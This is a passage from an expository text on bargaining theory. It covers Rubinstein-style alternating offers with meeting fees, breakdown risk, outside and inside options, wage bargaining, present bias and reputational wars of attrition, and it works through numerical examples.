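Letting a party who hears an offer leave for good, with no trade and no further costs, fixes the problem. Costs already incurred are sunk, so leaving is worth zero from then on. The buyer will leave if the seller asks for more than 100, so the seller asks for exactly 100. If the buyer opens, the price is 99.90. These are the prices that Rubinstein found by restricting the offers, and they no longer depend on how high a price the rules allow. The result holds even if only the buyer can leave, and only in response to the seller's first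 offer.

The right to leave saves the buyer from a loss but gives the buyer none of the surplus. With fixed costs, the party with the lower cost still takes all of it. Leaving also has to be free, as the published version of Schweighofer-Kodritsch's paper specifies. If the buyer had to pay a cancellation fee of 5, for instance, the seller could ask for 105. Clara Ponsati and József Sákovics showed in 1998 that the outcome of Rubinstein's game also depends on when the parties may leave.

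### A fee for every meeting

In all these cases the talks begin, but Anderlini and Felli (1999), in *Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation*, study a cost that can prevent them from starting. At the beginning of each round, the seller and the buyer decide separately whether to pay their fees, f_S for the seller and f_B for the buyer. If both pay, one makes an offer and the other answers. If either doesn't, nothing happens until the next round. The fee could be the income a party gives up by spending time negotiating. Unlike the per-round costs above, it is due even in the round that ends in agreement.

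The parties can reach an agreement in equilibrium only if

δ_S(v − c − f_S − f_B) ≥ f_S and δ_B(v − c − f_S − f_B) ≥ f_B.

The parties meet only if the surplus left after one round's fees, discounted for one round's delay, is at least as large as each party's own fee. Suppose the seller's fee is 10 and the buyer's is 28. A single meeting would leave 22 for them to share, so trade would benefit both. But they never meet, because 22 is less than the buyer's fee even before discounting.

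The reason is that the fees are sunk by the time anyone makes an offer.

1. The seller attends only if the expected gain covers the fee of 10. After paying 28, the buyer can therefore never come away from any round with more than 22.
2. When it is the seller's turn to make an offer, the seller only has to leave the buyer what refusing would bring, which is at most 22. That doesn't cover the 28 that the buyer paid to attend, so the buyer stays away whenever the seller is due to make the offer.
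3. Only the buyer's turns remain. But then the buyer makes every offer, and a party that only ever hears offers gets nothing. The seller won't pay 10 for that.

This is a form of hold-up with cause and effect reversed. In the usual account, one party can exploit the other's investment because they can't write a complete contract. Here the prospect of exploitation prevents them from making a contract at all. Anderlini and Felli present the result as a failure of the Coase theorem, which says that well-informed people with clear property rights will achieve every available gain by bargaining. Ronald Coase assumed that bargaining was free, and later said he meant the theorem to show how unrealistic that assumption is.

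Part of the problem is that the parties know beforehand who will make the offer. If they tossed a fair coin to decide this after paying their fees, they could agree whenever neither fee was more than half the surplus. Fees of 10 and 28 would then no longer prevent a trade, because the buyer would have an even chance of making an offer that takes up to 60. Fees of 10 and 35 would still prevent one, because 35 is more than half the surplus.

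### Small fees

Even a small fee allows many equilibrium prices instead of Rubinstein's single one. Suppose offers are monthly and each party pays a fee of 0.10. Without the fee, the seller would open at 80.08. With it, any price from 40.70 to 99.90 is an equilibrium outcome when the seller opens, and the parties may also agree after a delay of any length. There is always an equilibrium in which they never meet.

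That last equilibrium survives even if one party pays first and the other sees it, so it is more than a failure to coordinate. Suppose the seller has paid and both parties expect no meetings after today. The buyer would get nothing by refusing an offer, so the seller would offer next to nothing. Knowing this, the buyer doesn't pay to attend. A deadline, however distant, makes no trade the only outcome, by backward induction. Whoever hears the last offer would get nothing, so they don't attend. That makes the round before it the last one, and the same reasoning applies back to the start.

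An equilibrium in which the parties meet needs a punishment for staying away. If they were sure to agree next month whatever happened today, the seller would, by the usual argument, offer the buyer exactly as much as the buyer would gain by waiting. The buyer could then skip today's meeting, lose nothing by the wait and save the fee. So the buyer attends only if staying away would make things worse, for instance because the parties would then not meet for a long time. Such a punishment also hurts the seller.

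The parties may not carry out the punishment, since both would prefer to forget the missed meeting and start again. Anderlini and Felli model this by assuming some chance in each round that both parties forget everything except the date. They then know that they haven't agreed, but not whether somebody stayed away or somebody turned down a mean offer, so they can't punish the first or reward the second. If forgetting is likely enough, the parties never meet, however small the fees. This is an odd way to model a fresh start, since people who make up after a quarrel usually remember what it was about, and Anderlini and Felli call it a first step. Their result that small fees leave the price almost entirely undetermined doesn't depend on it.

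The outcome also depends on what happens when only one party stops paying. In Anderlini and Felli's game, the talks are only delayed. In *Costly Bargaining as a War of Attrition*, Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch (2018) assume that a party who stops paying drops out and the other takes the entire surplus. They also assume that neither party can see whether the other has paid. When the fee is small and both parties are patient, every equilibrium in which the two behave alike is a war of attrition, in which each keeps paying in the hope that the other will give up first.

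## What if the talks can break down or a party can leave?

So far, a party that refuses an offer has lost only time and fees. A refusal can also end the talks, either because something outside the parties' control intervenes or because one of them walks away. The risk of an accidental breakdown moves the price toward an equal division, while the right to walk away often has no effect on it.

### The risk of a breakdown

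Muthoo (2009), in *Risk of Breakdown*, suggests that bargainers may get fed up as talks drag on and walk out unpredictably. A buyer's financing might also fall through. The breakdown risk (λ) is the rate at which such events end the talks for good. If λ is 10% a year, talks have about a 9.5% chance of collapsing within a year. We assume for now that a collapse leaves both parties with nothing.

A party that refuses an offer now reaches the next round only with probability e^(−λΔ). Its expected gain from waiting therefore shrinks for two reasons, and the two indifference conditions become

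v − p_S = e^(−(r_B + λ)Δ)(v − p_B) and p_B − c = e^(−(r_S + λ)Δ)(p_S − c).

These are Rubinstein's conditions with r + λ in place of r, so the earlier solution and the proof that it is unique still apply. With very short rounds, the seller's share of the surplus is

(r_B + λ)/(r_S + r_B + 2λ),

and the weights in the asymmetric Nash solution change from 1/r to 1/(r + λ). In the example, a λ of 10% turns discount rates of 5% and 10% into effective rates of 15% and 20%. The price falls from 80 to 40 + 60 × 20/35, or about 74.29. If offers come only once a year, the risk also makes the first offer more valuable. The seller would open at 76.83 and the buyer at 71.70, a gap of 5.13 instead of 2.00.

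A risk of breakdown that both parties share hurts the more patient seller, who has more to lose. At a price of 80, discounting costs each party 2 a year. A 10% yearly risk of breakdown costs the seller, who stands to gain 40, another 4 a year, but costs the buyer only 2. Waiting now costs the seller more than the buyer, so the price falls until waiting costs each of them 5.14 a year.

As λ grows, the discount rates make up a smaller share of the effective rates. At a λ of 100% a year, the effective rates are 105% and 110%, and the price is 70.70. When λ is very large, the price approaches 70, as if the parties were equally patient. Even a λ of 5%, at which talks would last 20 years on average, equals the seller's discount rate and so doubles the seller's effective rate. Most real talks are surely more fragile than that, so a difference of a few percentage points in discount rates should usually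 affect the price less than the basic model predicts.

Differences in attitudes to risk, rather than in patience, can determine how the parties split the surplus. The calculation above assumes that a party values an even chance of gaining 40 the same as a certain gain of 20. In a version of the model that Binmore and colleagues analyzed in 1986, the parties don't mind waiting and settle only because any refusal might end the talks. A party's utility function then describes its attitude to gambles. As the risk of breakdown in each round becomes negligible, the price approaches Nash's original solution for those functions. If the seller is neutral about risk and the buyer's utility is the square root of the gain, the price is again 80. The seller gets two-thirds of the surplus, this time because the buyer is more afraid of losing the deal.

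### What a breakdown leaves behind

If the talks break down, a party may still get a second-best deal. Let b_S and b_B be what the seller and the buyer would gain in that case. To use Nash's formula, an economist needs to know how these amounts affect the disagreement point.

The rule that Binmore and colleagues give in their 1989 survey is to work out what each party would receive if neither ever gave way. Each would wait until the talks collapsed and then collect b. Since the date of the collapse is random, the value of this today is

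q = λb/(r + λ).

The price then maximises the weighted product of the gains above these amounts:

(p − c − q_S)^(1/(r_S + λ)) × (v − p − q_B)^(1/(r_B + λ)).

Suppose a breakdown would leave the buyer with a gain of 15 and the seller with nothing, and λ is 10%. The buyer's disagreement payoff is 0.10 × 15/0.20, or 7.50. The parties divide the remaining 52.50 of the surplus in the ratio of their weights, four to three in the seller's favor. The seller gains 30, so the price is 70. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk.

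| Breakdown risk per year | Average time to a breakdown | Price if a breakdown leaves nothing | Price if it leaves the buyer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 80.00 | 80.00 |
| 1% | 100 years | 78.82 | 77.94 |
| 5% | 20 years | 76.00 | 73.00 |
| 10% | 10 years | 74.29 | 70.00 |
| 100% | 1 year | 70.70 | 63.72 |
| Very large | almost none | 70.00 | 62.50 |

At a risk of 1% a year, the buyer is so unlikely to need the second-best deal that it lowers the price by less than 1. When the risk is very large, the buyer gets the full 15 that deal is worth, and the parties split the remaining 45 equally. This is close to the case Nash had in mind in 1950. When the risk λ is tiny compared with the discount rates, the disagreement point is zero for both parties and only patience matters.

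### The outside-option principle

Now suppose that nothing threatens the talks, but the buyer may leave to buy from someone else. An outside option is what a party gets by leaving of its own accord. Let e_B be the buyer's gain from doing so, and suppose the buyer can leave only just after hearing and refusing an offer. A buyer who hears the seller's price now has three choices: accept it, refuse and stay, or refuse and leave. The seller has to match the better of the last two:

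v − p_S = the larger of e_B and δ_B(v − p_B).

With very short rounds, a buyer who stays can expect a gain of 20. If the option is worth 15, the buyer would rather stay. The seller knows this, so a threat to leave has no effect and the price is still 80. If the option is worth 30, the buyer would leave rather than pay 80. The seller therefore asks for 70, which gives the buyer a gain of 30, and the buyer accepts.

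Economists call this the outside-option principle. An option matters only if it is better than what the party would get by staying, and then the party gets the value of the option and no more. The buyer can't use an option worth 30 to get a price of 65, because the seller would refuse and ask for 70 a moment later, and the buyer would have no reason to turn that down. Similarly, the seller could use an option worth 45 to get a price of 85, but no higher. If the seller had an option worth 45 and the buyer had one worth 30, together they would exceed the surplus of 60, and the two would not trade.

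Economists have often added outside options to the disagreement point instead. The parties would then set aside the value of the buyer's option for the buyer and divide the rest in the usual two-to-one ratio.

| Buyer's outside option | Price under the outside-option principle | Price if the option is the disagreement point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.00 | 80.00 |
| 10 | 80.00 | 73.33 |
| 15 | 80.00 | 70.00 |
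| 20 | 80.00 | 66.67 |
| 30 | 70.00 | 60.00 |
| 45 | 55.00 | 50.00 |

The second rule would be right if disagreement forced the buyer to take the option almost at once, as a breakdown does when λ is large. The weights would then be equal, so the prices in the last column would also change. The rule is wrong when the buyer can decline the option. An economist therefore needs to know whether a party would have to take its alternative or could choose to.

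*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two rules with people who bargained under alternating offers. The clearest test is an option too small to be worth taking. In the running example, an option of 15 lowers the price by 10 under the conventional rule but not at all under the principle. In the experiment, the principle's prediction that such options are irrelevant performed well compared with the conventional prediction.

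The theoretical support is less unanimous. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a different bargaining model and reached very different conclusions about outside options. Binmore and colleagues called this worrying, although the two models aren't strictly comparable.

### When a party may leave

The principle depends on when the buyer can leave. If the buyer can leave only after refusing an offer from the seller, the seller always has a last chance to save the deal, as in face-to-face haggling. Over the telephone, a buyer can make an offer, hear it refused and hang up. Avner Shaked showed that letting the buyer leave at that point can produce many equilibria.

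Suppose the buyer's outside option is worth 30, and the buyer can take it only after the seller has refused the buyer's own offer. If the seller expects the buyer to leave after a refusal, the buyer can get the good for barely more than 40, because refusing would bring the seller nothing. The threat to leave is credible if both expect the buyer to gain less than 30 by staying, but not if they expect the buyer to gain more. Either expectation can be consistent with rational play from then on. With very short rounds, any price from 40 to 70 can be an equilibrium.

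If the buyer's outside option is worth 15, the price is still 80, because the buyer can count on about 20 by staying. The principle therefore still holds for small options, which don't affect the price, but not for larger ones, which no longer determine it.

Even small outside options matter if both parties can leave after any refusal. *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* (Cunyat 1998) explains this result, which is due to Clara Ponsati and József Sákovics. Whoever makes an offer can turn it into an ultimatum by threatening to leave. That party may expect to get nothing when answering the other's ultimatum tomorrow, so leaving today is no worse than staying, even if their outside option is worth nothing. In the example, the seller could open at 100 and the buyer would pay it, though other prices are also equilibria.

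*Opting out* (2004) reports an experiment comparing "bazaars", where only the party answering an offer can leave, with "high-tech markets", where the proposer can leave too. In theory, the first proposer should get much more in a high-tech market, because the other side can no longer threaten to delay. The results agree with the theory once the analysis allows for a substantial group of participants who dislike unequal outcomes.

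Outside options can also change while the parties talk. When only the party answering an offer can leave, a usually poor option may still affect the price if it will be good enough at one later date. In a model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, which Cunyat also describes, each offer improves the other side's outside option, so a generous offer would give the other side a reason to leave and take that option. The parties therefore begin with offers that neither takes seriously and agree only later, unless one of them would lose so little by leaving that it prefers to leave at once.

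### When the option is another buyer

In all these cases the option has a fixed value, but a seller's main alternative is often a second buyer, who will also bargain. Suppose a rival buyer values the good at 85 and all three people are equally patient, so the price would be 70 without the rival.

The rival's effect on the price depends on how the seller can bargain with the two buyers. Binmore and colleagues describe two procedures that Binmore had studied in 1985. In one, the seller names a price to both buyers, and if they refuse, both make counteroffers at the same time. With very short rounds, the first buyer then has to pay about 85 to keep the good from the rival. In the other, the seller telephones one buyer at a time and can switch buyers only when it is the seller's turn to make an offer. The price then stays near 70, because the seller's threat to call the rival is not credible.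 The rival would haggle too, so calling him would bring only about 62.50.

In the 2025 paper *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea let the seller choose which buyer to approach in each round, and a coin toss decides who names the price. If everyone's strategy ignores past rounds, the price approaches the higher of 70 and the rival's value, which here is 85, in line with the outside-option principle. The seller needs to approach the rival only very rarely to get this result.

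Once strategies can depend on past rounds, the price can be anything from 70 to 100. The good may also go to the rival, who values it less, and the sale may come late. Abreu and Manea trace these outcomes to two kinds of expectation.

- The price can fall below 85 if everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after a failed round. That buyer then has little to fear from refusing, because a refusal doesn't send the seller to the competition.
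- The price can rise above 85 if the first buyer expects a refusal to cause a long delay. The seller would spend several rounds failing to agree with the rival before coming back, and the buyer pays more now to avoid the wait. The seller would go through with this because returning early would lead to a lower price.

If chance decides which buyer the seller meets, the range is narrower. With a rival whose value is 85, the price can still be as high as 100. Abreu and Manea construct equilibria in which it is as low as about 82.94, and prove that it can't fall below 77.50. With a rival whose value is below 70, the only possible price is 70, whereas a seller who chooses between the buyers could still get anything from 70 to 100.

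Abreu and Manea restore the principle by ruling out both kinds of expectation. Their first condition is that a failed round with a buyer does not make that buyer dramatically more likely to get the good, relative to the rival. Their second is that the seller never approaches a buyer hoping the talks will fail. Both conditions look reasonable for an ordinary sale, and they are weaker than requiring everyone to ignore the past. Abreu and Manea leave researchers to judge where the conditions apply. For example, a seller known for returning to the same customer would violate the first.

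In a large market, each trader's options depend on other traders' options, since a buyer's alternative is a second seller, whose own alternative may be a third buyer. Talamàs (2019) models such markets in *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options* and finds that, as delays become negligible, the gains approach a generalised Nash solution that always gives a single prediction. The options form a hierarchy, so some economic shocks spread down from the top of the market but never up.

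### Income while the talks continue

A party may also receive something for as long as the talks last. In *Inside Options*, Muthoo (2009) considers a homeowner who enjoys living in the house until it sells. Suppose living there is worth 2 a year to the seller in the example. At a discount rate of 5%, 2 a year forever is worth 40 today, which is the seller's cost, so the price of 80 already accounts for it. If living there were worth 2.60 a year, the cost would be 52 and the price would be 84.

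Any other income during the talks works like a running cost with the opposite sign. If the seller receives an extra 0.60 a year until the parties agree, the price rises by 0.60/0.15, or 4, because the seller loses less by refusing an offer. Unlike an outside option, this income affects the price however small it is. If the talks might collapse, a party that receives an extra f a year while waiting has a disagreement payoff of (f + λb)/(r + λ), which combines that income with b, the party's payoff after a breakdown.

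The distinction matters when modelling strikes, where Binmore and colleagues advise economists to base the disagreement point on what the two sides receive during the strike. Suppose the good is a day's work, repeated every day, which costs the worker 40 in effort and is worth 100 to the employer. With the usual discount rates, the daily wage is 80. If the worker would receive strike pay of 6 a day, the wage rises to 82. If the employer could also earn 12 a day during a strike by selling from stock, the wage falls to 74. An offer of permanent work elsewhere at 70, with the same effort, would change none of these wages, because the worker would earn more by staying.

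Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, describe talks between General Motors and the United Auto Workers in the same terms. The union saves up a strike fund and the company builds up inventories so each can hold out longer. Neither side seriously considers parting for good, so Hall and Milgrom infer that a law making it more expensive to dismiss strikers would not affect the wage.

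### Why wages may respond little to unemployment

Hall and Milgrom apply this reasoning to a puzzle about recessions. In the standard model of unemployment, by Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides, a worker and an employer who fail to agree immediately go back to searching for someone else, so the outside option is part of the disagreement point. When productivity falls, jobs elsewhere get worse too, so the worker accepts a much lower wage. In Hall and Milgrom's calibration, the value of wages over a job changes 93% as much as the value of what the worker produces. Employers' profit from hiring therefore hardly changes, and neither does unemployment.

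Hall and Milgrom estimate that changes in productivity account for a standard deviation of 0.68 percentage points in US unemployment, out of a total of 1.50. The standard model produces only about 0.17 percentage points.

In Hall and Milgrom's model, an employer and a worker take turns making wage offers, and a refusal normally means another day of talks. For each day of delay, the employer loses 23% of a worker's daily output, while the worker gets unemployment benefits and free time worth 71% of it. Neither amount depends on how many people are out of work. Unemployment affects the talks mainly through a 0.55% chance each day that the job opportunity disappears and the worker has to start searching again. So when productivity falls in a slump, the wage falls by less. Employers earn less from each new worker, so they recruit less, and unemployment rises.

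Hall and Milgrom chose the 0.55% so that this model would reproduce the figure of 0.68, and chose the employer's cost of delay so that it would reproduce the average unemployment rate. These matches are therefore weak evidence that people bargain this way. A better argument for the model is that it works with plausible assumptions about workers. Marcus Hagedorn and Iourii Manovskii can also match the 0.68 while leaving the outside option in the disagreement point, but only if labor supply responds to wages more than twice as strongly as most research finds.

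Patience barely affects the wage in Hall and Milgrom's model. They give both sides the same discount rate, about 0.019% per working day. The daily chance of losing the job opportunity is nearly 30 times as large, so even an employer who discounted twice as fast as the worker would pay only slightly more.

### When the parties choose how to behave during a dispute

So far, the payoffs while the parties disagree have been fixed. But a union can decide after each refusal whether to strike or keep working at the old wage, and two firms discussing a merger can decide how fiercely to compete while they negotiate. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, add such choices to Rubinstein's game and find that they can bring back many equilibria, some with long delays, even though neither party has private information.

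In one of their examples, two equally patient parties, A and B, bargain over a surplus of 1 per period. After each rejected offer, each party decides whether to cooperate for that period. If both cooperate, each gets 0.4. If only one does, that party loses 0.2 and the other gets 0.6. If neither does, both get nothing. In a single period, each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If they never cooperate, the game is the same as Rubinstein's, and each gets about half the surplus when both are patient.

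Another equilibrium favors B. Whenever B refuses an offer, A cooperates for one period while B does not, and B repays A's loss of 0.2 with a better offer in the next period. B repays only if A cooperated. B gains 0.4 in each such period, so B loses less by refusing A's offers. As a result, A's share is only about 0.3 when A makes the first offer. If B breaks the pattern, they return to the equal division, which is worse for B.

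The repayment works because B gains more from A's cooperation than A loses by it. In a second example, a party that cooperates alone loses 1.1 and gives the other only 0.9. B would then have to repay more than B received, so neither party cooperates, and immediate agreement on Rubinstein's division is again the only equilibrium. When there are many equilibria, the threat of switching to a worse one can also keep both parties from making a serious offer for some time. How long the delay can last depends on what the parties can do to each other during the dispute, and making offers faster doesn't reduce the number of rounds they waste.

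*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences* (Houba and Wen, 2006) settled a dispute about the worst outcome that a firm could face in models of strikes if it was less patient than the union. Earlier proofs had assumed that no future course of the talks could be worth more to the two sides together than an immediate agreement. That is true in Rubinstein's game, where the parties get nothing while they wait, but it can fail when the parties differ in patience and the old terms already pay both of them.

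Suppose the old terms split a yearly surplus of 1 equally between the seller and the buyer, and a new agreement must fix their shares permanently. They could keep the old terms for ten years and then give the seller everything. The seller, who discounts at 5% a year, would value this plan as much as receiving 0.80 a year forever. The buyer, who discounts at 10%, would value it as much as 0.32 a year forever. These values add up to 1.12, while the shares in an immediate permanent division add up to only 1. The plan pays the impatient buyer early and the patient seller late, so both can prefer it to an immediate agreement that gives the seller 0.75 and the buyer 0.25.

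## Does patience still help when discounting is uneven or patience is hidden?

So far each party has discounted at one constant rate, and each has known the other's. If the rate isn't constant, patience usually still helps, but it must be patience about the very next round. If the parties hide something from each other, whether patience helps depends on what they hide, and in one well-studied model the buyer even does better by being impatient.

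### Present bias

Many people mind a delay that starts today more than an equal delay that starts later, which economists call present bias. A common model of it, introduced by David Laibson in 1997, adds a parameter β between 0 and 1. A gain received now counts in full, and a gain received t rounds from now keeps the fraction βδ^t of its value.

Suppose the buyer has a β of 0.9 on top of the usual 10% rate, and the seller has no present bias. Waiting a year from today lowers the value of a gain to this buyer by 18.6%, but waiting from the fifth year to the sixth lowers it by only 9.5%. The buyer's plans can therefore change over time. Today, the buyer would rather gain 23 in the sixth year than 20 in the fifth, but when the fifth year arrives, the buyer prefers the 20.

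A party deciding whether to refuse an offer compares a gain now with a gain one round later. In the two indifference conditions, βδ therefore takes the place of δ:

v − p_S = β_Bδ_B(v − p_B) and p_B − c = β_Sδ_S(p_S − c).

The table gives the price when the seller makes the first offer.

| Length of a round | Buyer without present bias | Buyer with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 80.99 | 89.43 |
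| One month | 80.08 | 98.00 |
| One day | 80.00 | 99.93 |

Shorter rounds hurt the present-biased buyer, who loses at least a tenth of the gain by refusing an offer, even if the next one comes tomorrow, while the seller loses almost nothing. If both parties had a β of 0.9, very short rounds would give a price of 71.58 when the seller made the first offer and 68.42 when the buyer did. The discount rates would no longer affect the price, but the first proposer would still have an advantage.

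These extreme results take the β form literally, as if the present ended the moment the buyer refused. With a smoother form of present bias, the loss from a delay shrinks to zero as the delay does. Suppose a gain t years away keeps 1/(1 + 0.2t) of its value to the buyer. This buyer's discount rate starts at 20% a year and falls as the delay gets longer. With very short rounds, only the starting rate matters, so the price is 88. Over ten years, the buyer discounts as heavily as someone with a constant rate of 11%, so an economist who measured patience over that period would wrongly predict a price of about 81. Kodritsch (2012) warns against this mistake in *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining*.

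### When present bias leaves one equilibrium

Kodritsch, who now publishes as Schweighofer-Kodritsch, proved that if both parties are present-biased, there is a unique equilibrium, in which they agree immediately. Earlier work had considered only strategies that ignore the past. He assumes that the parties foresee their own changes of mind but can't bind their future selves, so each party chooses the best move now, given what they will want later.

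Let d(t) be the fraction of a gain's value that remains after t rounds, and let P(t) = d(t + 1)/d(t) be the fraction of that remainder left after one more round. Kodritsch's condition is that P(0) is no larger than any later P(t). The β form meets this condition because P(0) is βδ and every later P(t) is δ. Constant discounting also meets it because all the P(t) are equal.

The condition repairs a step in Shaked and Sutton's uniqueness proof. Let m be the least a party can gain in any equilibrium when it makes the first offer.

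1. A party that refuses an offer makes the next one. Suppose this leads to a gain of x after t more rounds. When that party makes its offer, it will value the outcome at d(t)x, which is at least m.
2. Today it values the same outcome at d(t + 1)x, which equals P(t) × d(t)x.
3. Since P(t) is at least P(0), refusing is worth at least P(0) × m today. The threat of a long delay can't push the party below what it would get from its worst immediate agreement next round.

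The rest of the proof then works as before. This version assumes the parties value money in proportion to its amount. *Essays on Bargaining Theory and Welfare when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent* (Kodritsch, 2013) extends the result to parties for whom each extra unit of money adds no more satisfaction than the one before.

### When a later delay hurts more

Step 3 fails if a party minds a delay that starts today less than one that starts in the near future. Kodritsch gives an extreme example, adapted here to a surplus of 60. The seller's discount factor is 10/11. The buyer values a gain next round at 99% of the same gain today, but values a gain two or more rounds away at nothing.

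If neither party's strategy depends on the past, the price is 46 when the seller makes the first offer. But the following plan is also an equilibrium, and it gives the seller everything.

- In round one, the seller asks for 100 and the buyer accepts.
- If the buyer refuses, the buyer offers only 40 in round two. The seller refuses, and they trade at 46 in round three.
- If the buyer offers more than 40 in round two and the seller refuses, they go back to the start of the plan, and the buyer pays 100 in round three.

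If the seller refuses an offer above 40 in round two, the seller can count on a gain of 60 a round later, so the seller won't take less than 94.55. Buying at that price would leave the buyer 5.45. If the buyer instead offers 40 and then buys at 46, the buyer gains 54 a round later, which is worth 53.46 in round two, so the buyer chooses to delay. But in round one, the buyer sees that refusing leads to a trade two rounds away, which is worthless to the buyer at that point, and so pays 100.

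In round one, the buyer would like to promise to offer 94.55 in round two. That promise would be worth 5.40 today, but the buyer won't want to keep it in round two. If the buyer opens the talks instead, the same plan starts from its second step, and the parties waste a round even though they know everything about each other.

A single number can still describe bargaining power in such cases. Kodritsch replaces P(0) with the smallest P(t) over a long enough stretch of the near future, so a party's bargaining power depends on when it is least patient during that stretch. Some experiments with money have found preferences of this kind over short delays. Such preferences could also arise when an outside event may end the talks and people misjudge small probabilities, or when a family or a state bargains across generations and each generation cares only partly about the next.

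### Why it pays to seem patient

Now suppose discount rates are constant again, but the seller doesn't know whether the buyer's is 10% or 2.5%. If the seller knew, the price with very short rounds would be 80 for the impatient buyer (10%) and 60 for the patient one (2.5%), so an impatient buyer who passed for patient would save 20.

Rubinstein analysed this problem in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985). The seller can learn from refusals, because a patient buyer loses less by refusing. But a single refusal is weak evidence of patience, because the impatient buyer can imitate a patient one for a month and, at a price of 80, lose only 0.17.

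The bargaining can have many equilibria because the rules of probability don't determine what the seller should conclude from an offer that neither kind of buyer was expected to make. If the seller would take any unexpectedly low offer as a sign of impatience, both kinds of buyer have a reason to stay with the expected price, which could be any of several prices. Rubinstein ruled out some of these equilibria by restricting the seller's beliefs. According to *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015), his solution involves almost no delay when little time passes between offers. That disappointed economists who had hoped hidden patience would explain strikes and long haggling.

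### Pretending to be stubborn

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study bargaining in which each party knows both discount rates, the seller's cost and the buyer's value, but thinks the other may be stubborn. A stubborn seller names a price and never accepts less, perhaps out of habit or convention, and a stubborn buyer never pays more than a fixed amount. A flexible party can pretend to be stubborn for as long as it likes.

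Suppose the seller asks for P and the buyer offers a lower price Q. A party that changes its demand reveals that it is flexible. Abreu and Gul show that when offers come quickly, that party then accepts the other's terms almost at once. Each party's only real decision is therefore when to give in, and the talks become a war of attrition.

Neither party can give in at a predictable moment, because the other would wait for it. Instead, the seller gives in at random at a yearly rate a_S, and the buyer at a rate a_B:

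a_S = r_B(v − P)/(P − Q) and a_B = r_S(Q − c)/(P − Q).

The seller must give in at a rate a_S that keeps a flexible buyer indifferent between giving in and waiting. Waiting costs the buyer r_B(v − P) a year and brings a chance a_S a year of saving P − Q. The seller's indifference determines a_B in the same way.

As time passes without a concession, each side becomes more convinced that the other is stubborn, and both must become certain at the same moment. Otherwise, the side that became certain first would give in at once. The other side would have stopped conceding shortly before, to wait for that concession, and the two sides' rates of concession would no longer balance.

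If the two parties are equally likely to be stubborn, the one that gives in at the lower rate would take longer to convince the other that it is stubborn. To catch up, it has to give in at the very start with some probability. Suppose the seller asks for 90 and the buyer offers 70. The seller then gives in at the rate a_S = 5% a year and the buyer at a_B = 7.5%, so the seller is the weaker side. If each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, the probability that the seller gives in at the start is 78%, averaged over flexible and stubborn sellers. It rises to 95% if the chance of being stubborn is one in ten thousand, and to 99% if it is one in a million.

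We can now see which price the seller should ask for when stubbornness is very rare. If the seller asks for 90, the buyer can offer slightly more than 60. That makes a_B larger than a_S, so the seller almost surely gives in and gets little more than 60. If the seller asks for 80, every lower offer makes a_B smaller than a_S, so the buyer is the one who gives in. At 80,

r_B(v − p) = r_S(p − c),

which is the condition from Rubinstein's model that waiting costs both parties the same. The seller again receives two-thirds of the surplus.

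The result depends on several conditions:

- Both parties can make offers often.
- Stubborn parties on each side make a wide range of demands, so that a flexible party can find one worth imitating.
- The chances of stubbornness are close to zero on both sides.
- Those chances shrink at comparable rates, a condition that Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2011), in *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*, state explicitly. If the seller's chance were always the square of the buyer's, such as one in a million against one in a thousand, the price would approach 70.

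When stubbornness is more common, the war of attrition can delay a deal for years. If the seller asked for 85 and the buyer offered 70, each would give in at a rate of 10% a year. With a 1% chance of stubbornness on each side, neither would give in at the start, and the first concession would come after about five years on average.

The exact procedure matters much less here than in Rubinstein's game. After the opening demands, the outcome doesn't depend on who makes offers when, as long as both parties can make them frequently. A seller who takes two days to reply when the buyer takes one would get 70 under alternating offers, but would still get 80 here. This supports the discount-rate formula without requiring strict alternation, but it relies on a tiny probability of irrational behavior, much as Rubinstein's result relies on the tiny loss from one round's delay. Abreu and Gul accept that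 critics could make the same objection to both, but argue that a theory needs some small departure of this kind to predict a single division.

### Facing the most patient opponent

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti combine the two kinds of doubt. The buyer's discount rate is again either 10% or 2.5%, and either party may be stubborn. If each stubborn type makes one demand at the outset and sticks to it, the outcome is almost unique. The parties agree nearly at once, and the seller gets about as much as if the buyer were known to be patient. In the example, the price is about 60, even if nine buyers in ten are impatient.

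Their 2011 draft explains why the rare patient buyer matters so much. Suppose nine-tenths of buyers are impatient and the buyer gives in at a rate of 10% a year. All the impatient buyers will have given in after about 23 years. But the war lasts until only stubborn buyers remain, which takes longer the rarer they are. When they are very rare, 23 years is a small part of the war, so the seller has to plan for the patient buyer.

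By the same arithmetic, if one buyer in a hundred is stubborn, the war can last 46 years, and the impatient buyers account for half of that time. If one in a million is stubborn, it can last 138 years, and the impatient buyers still account for a sixth. The prediction of 60 therefore holds only if stubbornness is far rarer than most negotiators would probably assume.

Whether patience helps also depends on how stubborn buyers behave. Abreu and colleagues next allow some stubborn buyers to stay silent for a while before making their demand. A patient buyer can then delay an opening offer without revealing that they are flexible, and the delay can serve as evidence of patience.

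A buyer might have to wait about 6.9 years to convince the seller that they are patient. An impatient buyer who pays 80 today gains 20. Waiting T years to buy at 60 would be worth 40e^(−0.10T) to that buyer, which falls to 20 after 6.9 years. A patient buyer would value the same wait at 33.64, more than the 20 from buying today, so only the patient buyer would choose to wait.

The seller may prefer this to selling at 60 immediately. If the two kinds of buyer are equally likely, the seller gains 40 now from one and 20 after 6.9 years from the other, which is worth 27.07 on average, compared with 20 from charging everyone 60. The equilibrium in Abreu and colleagues' model is more complicated, with some buyers choosing randomly between the two courses, but for many parameter values it also involves substantial delay, and the seller does much better than against a buyer known to be patient. The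 outcome also changes gradually with the proportion of patient buyers, so a tiny chance of meeting one no longer determines the price.

### When a more impatient buyer does better

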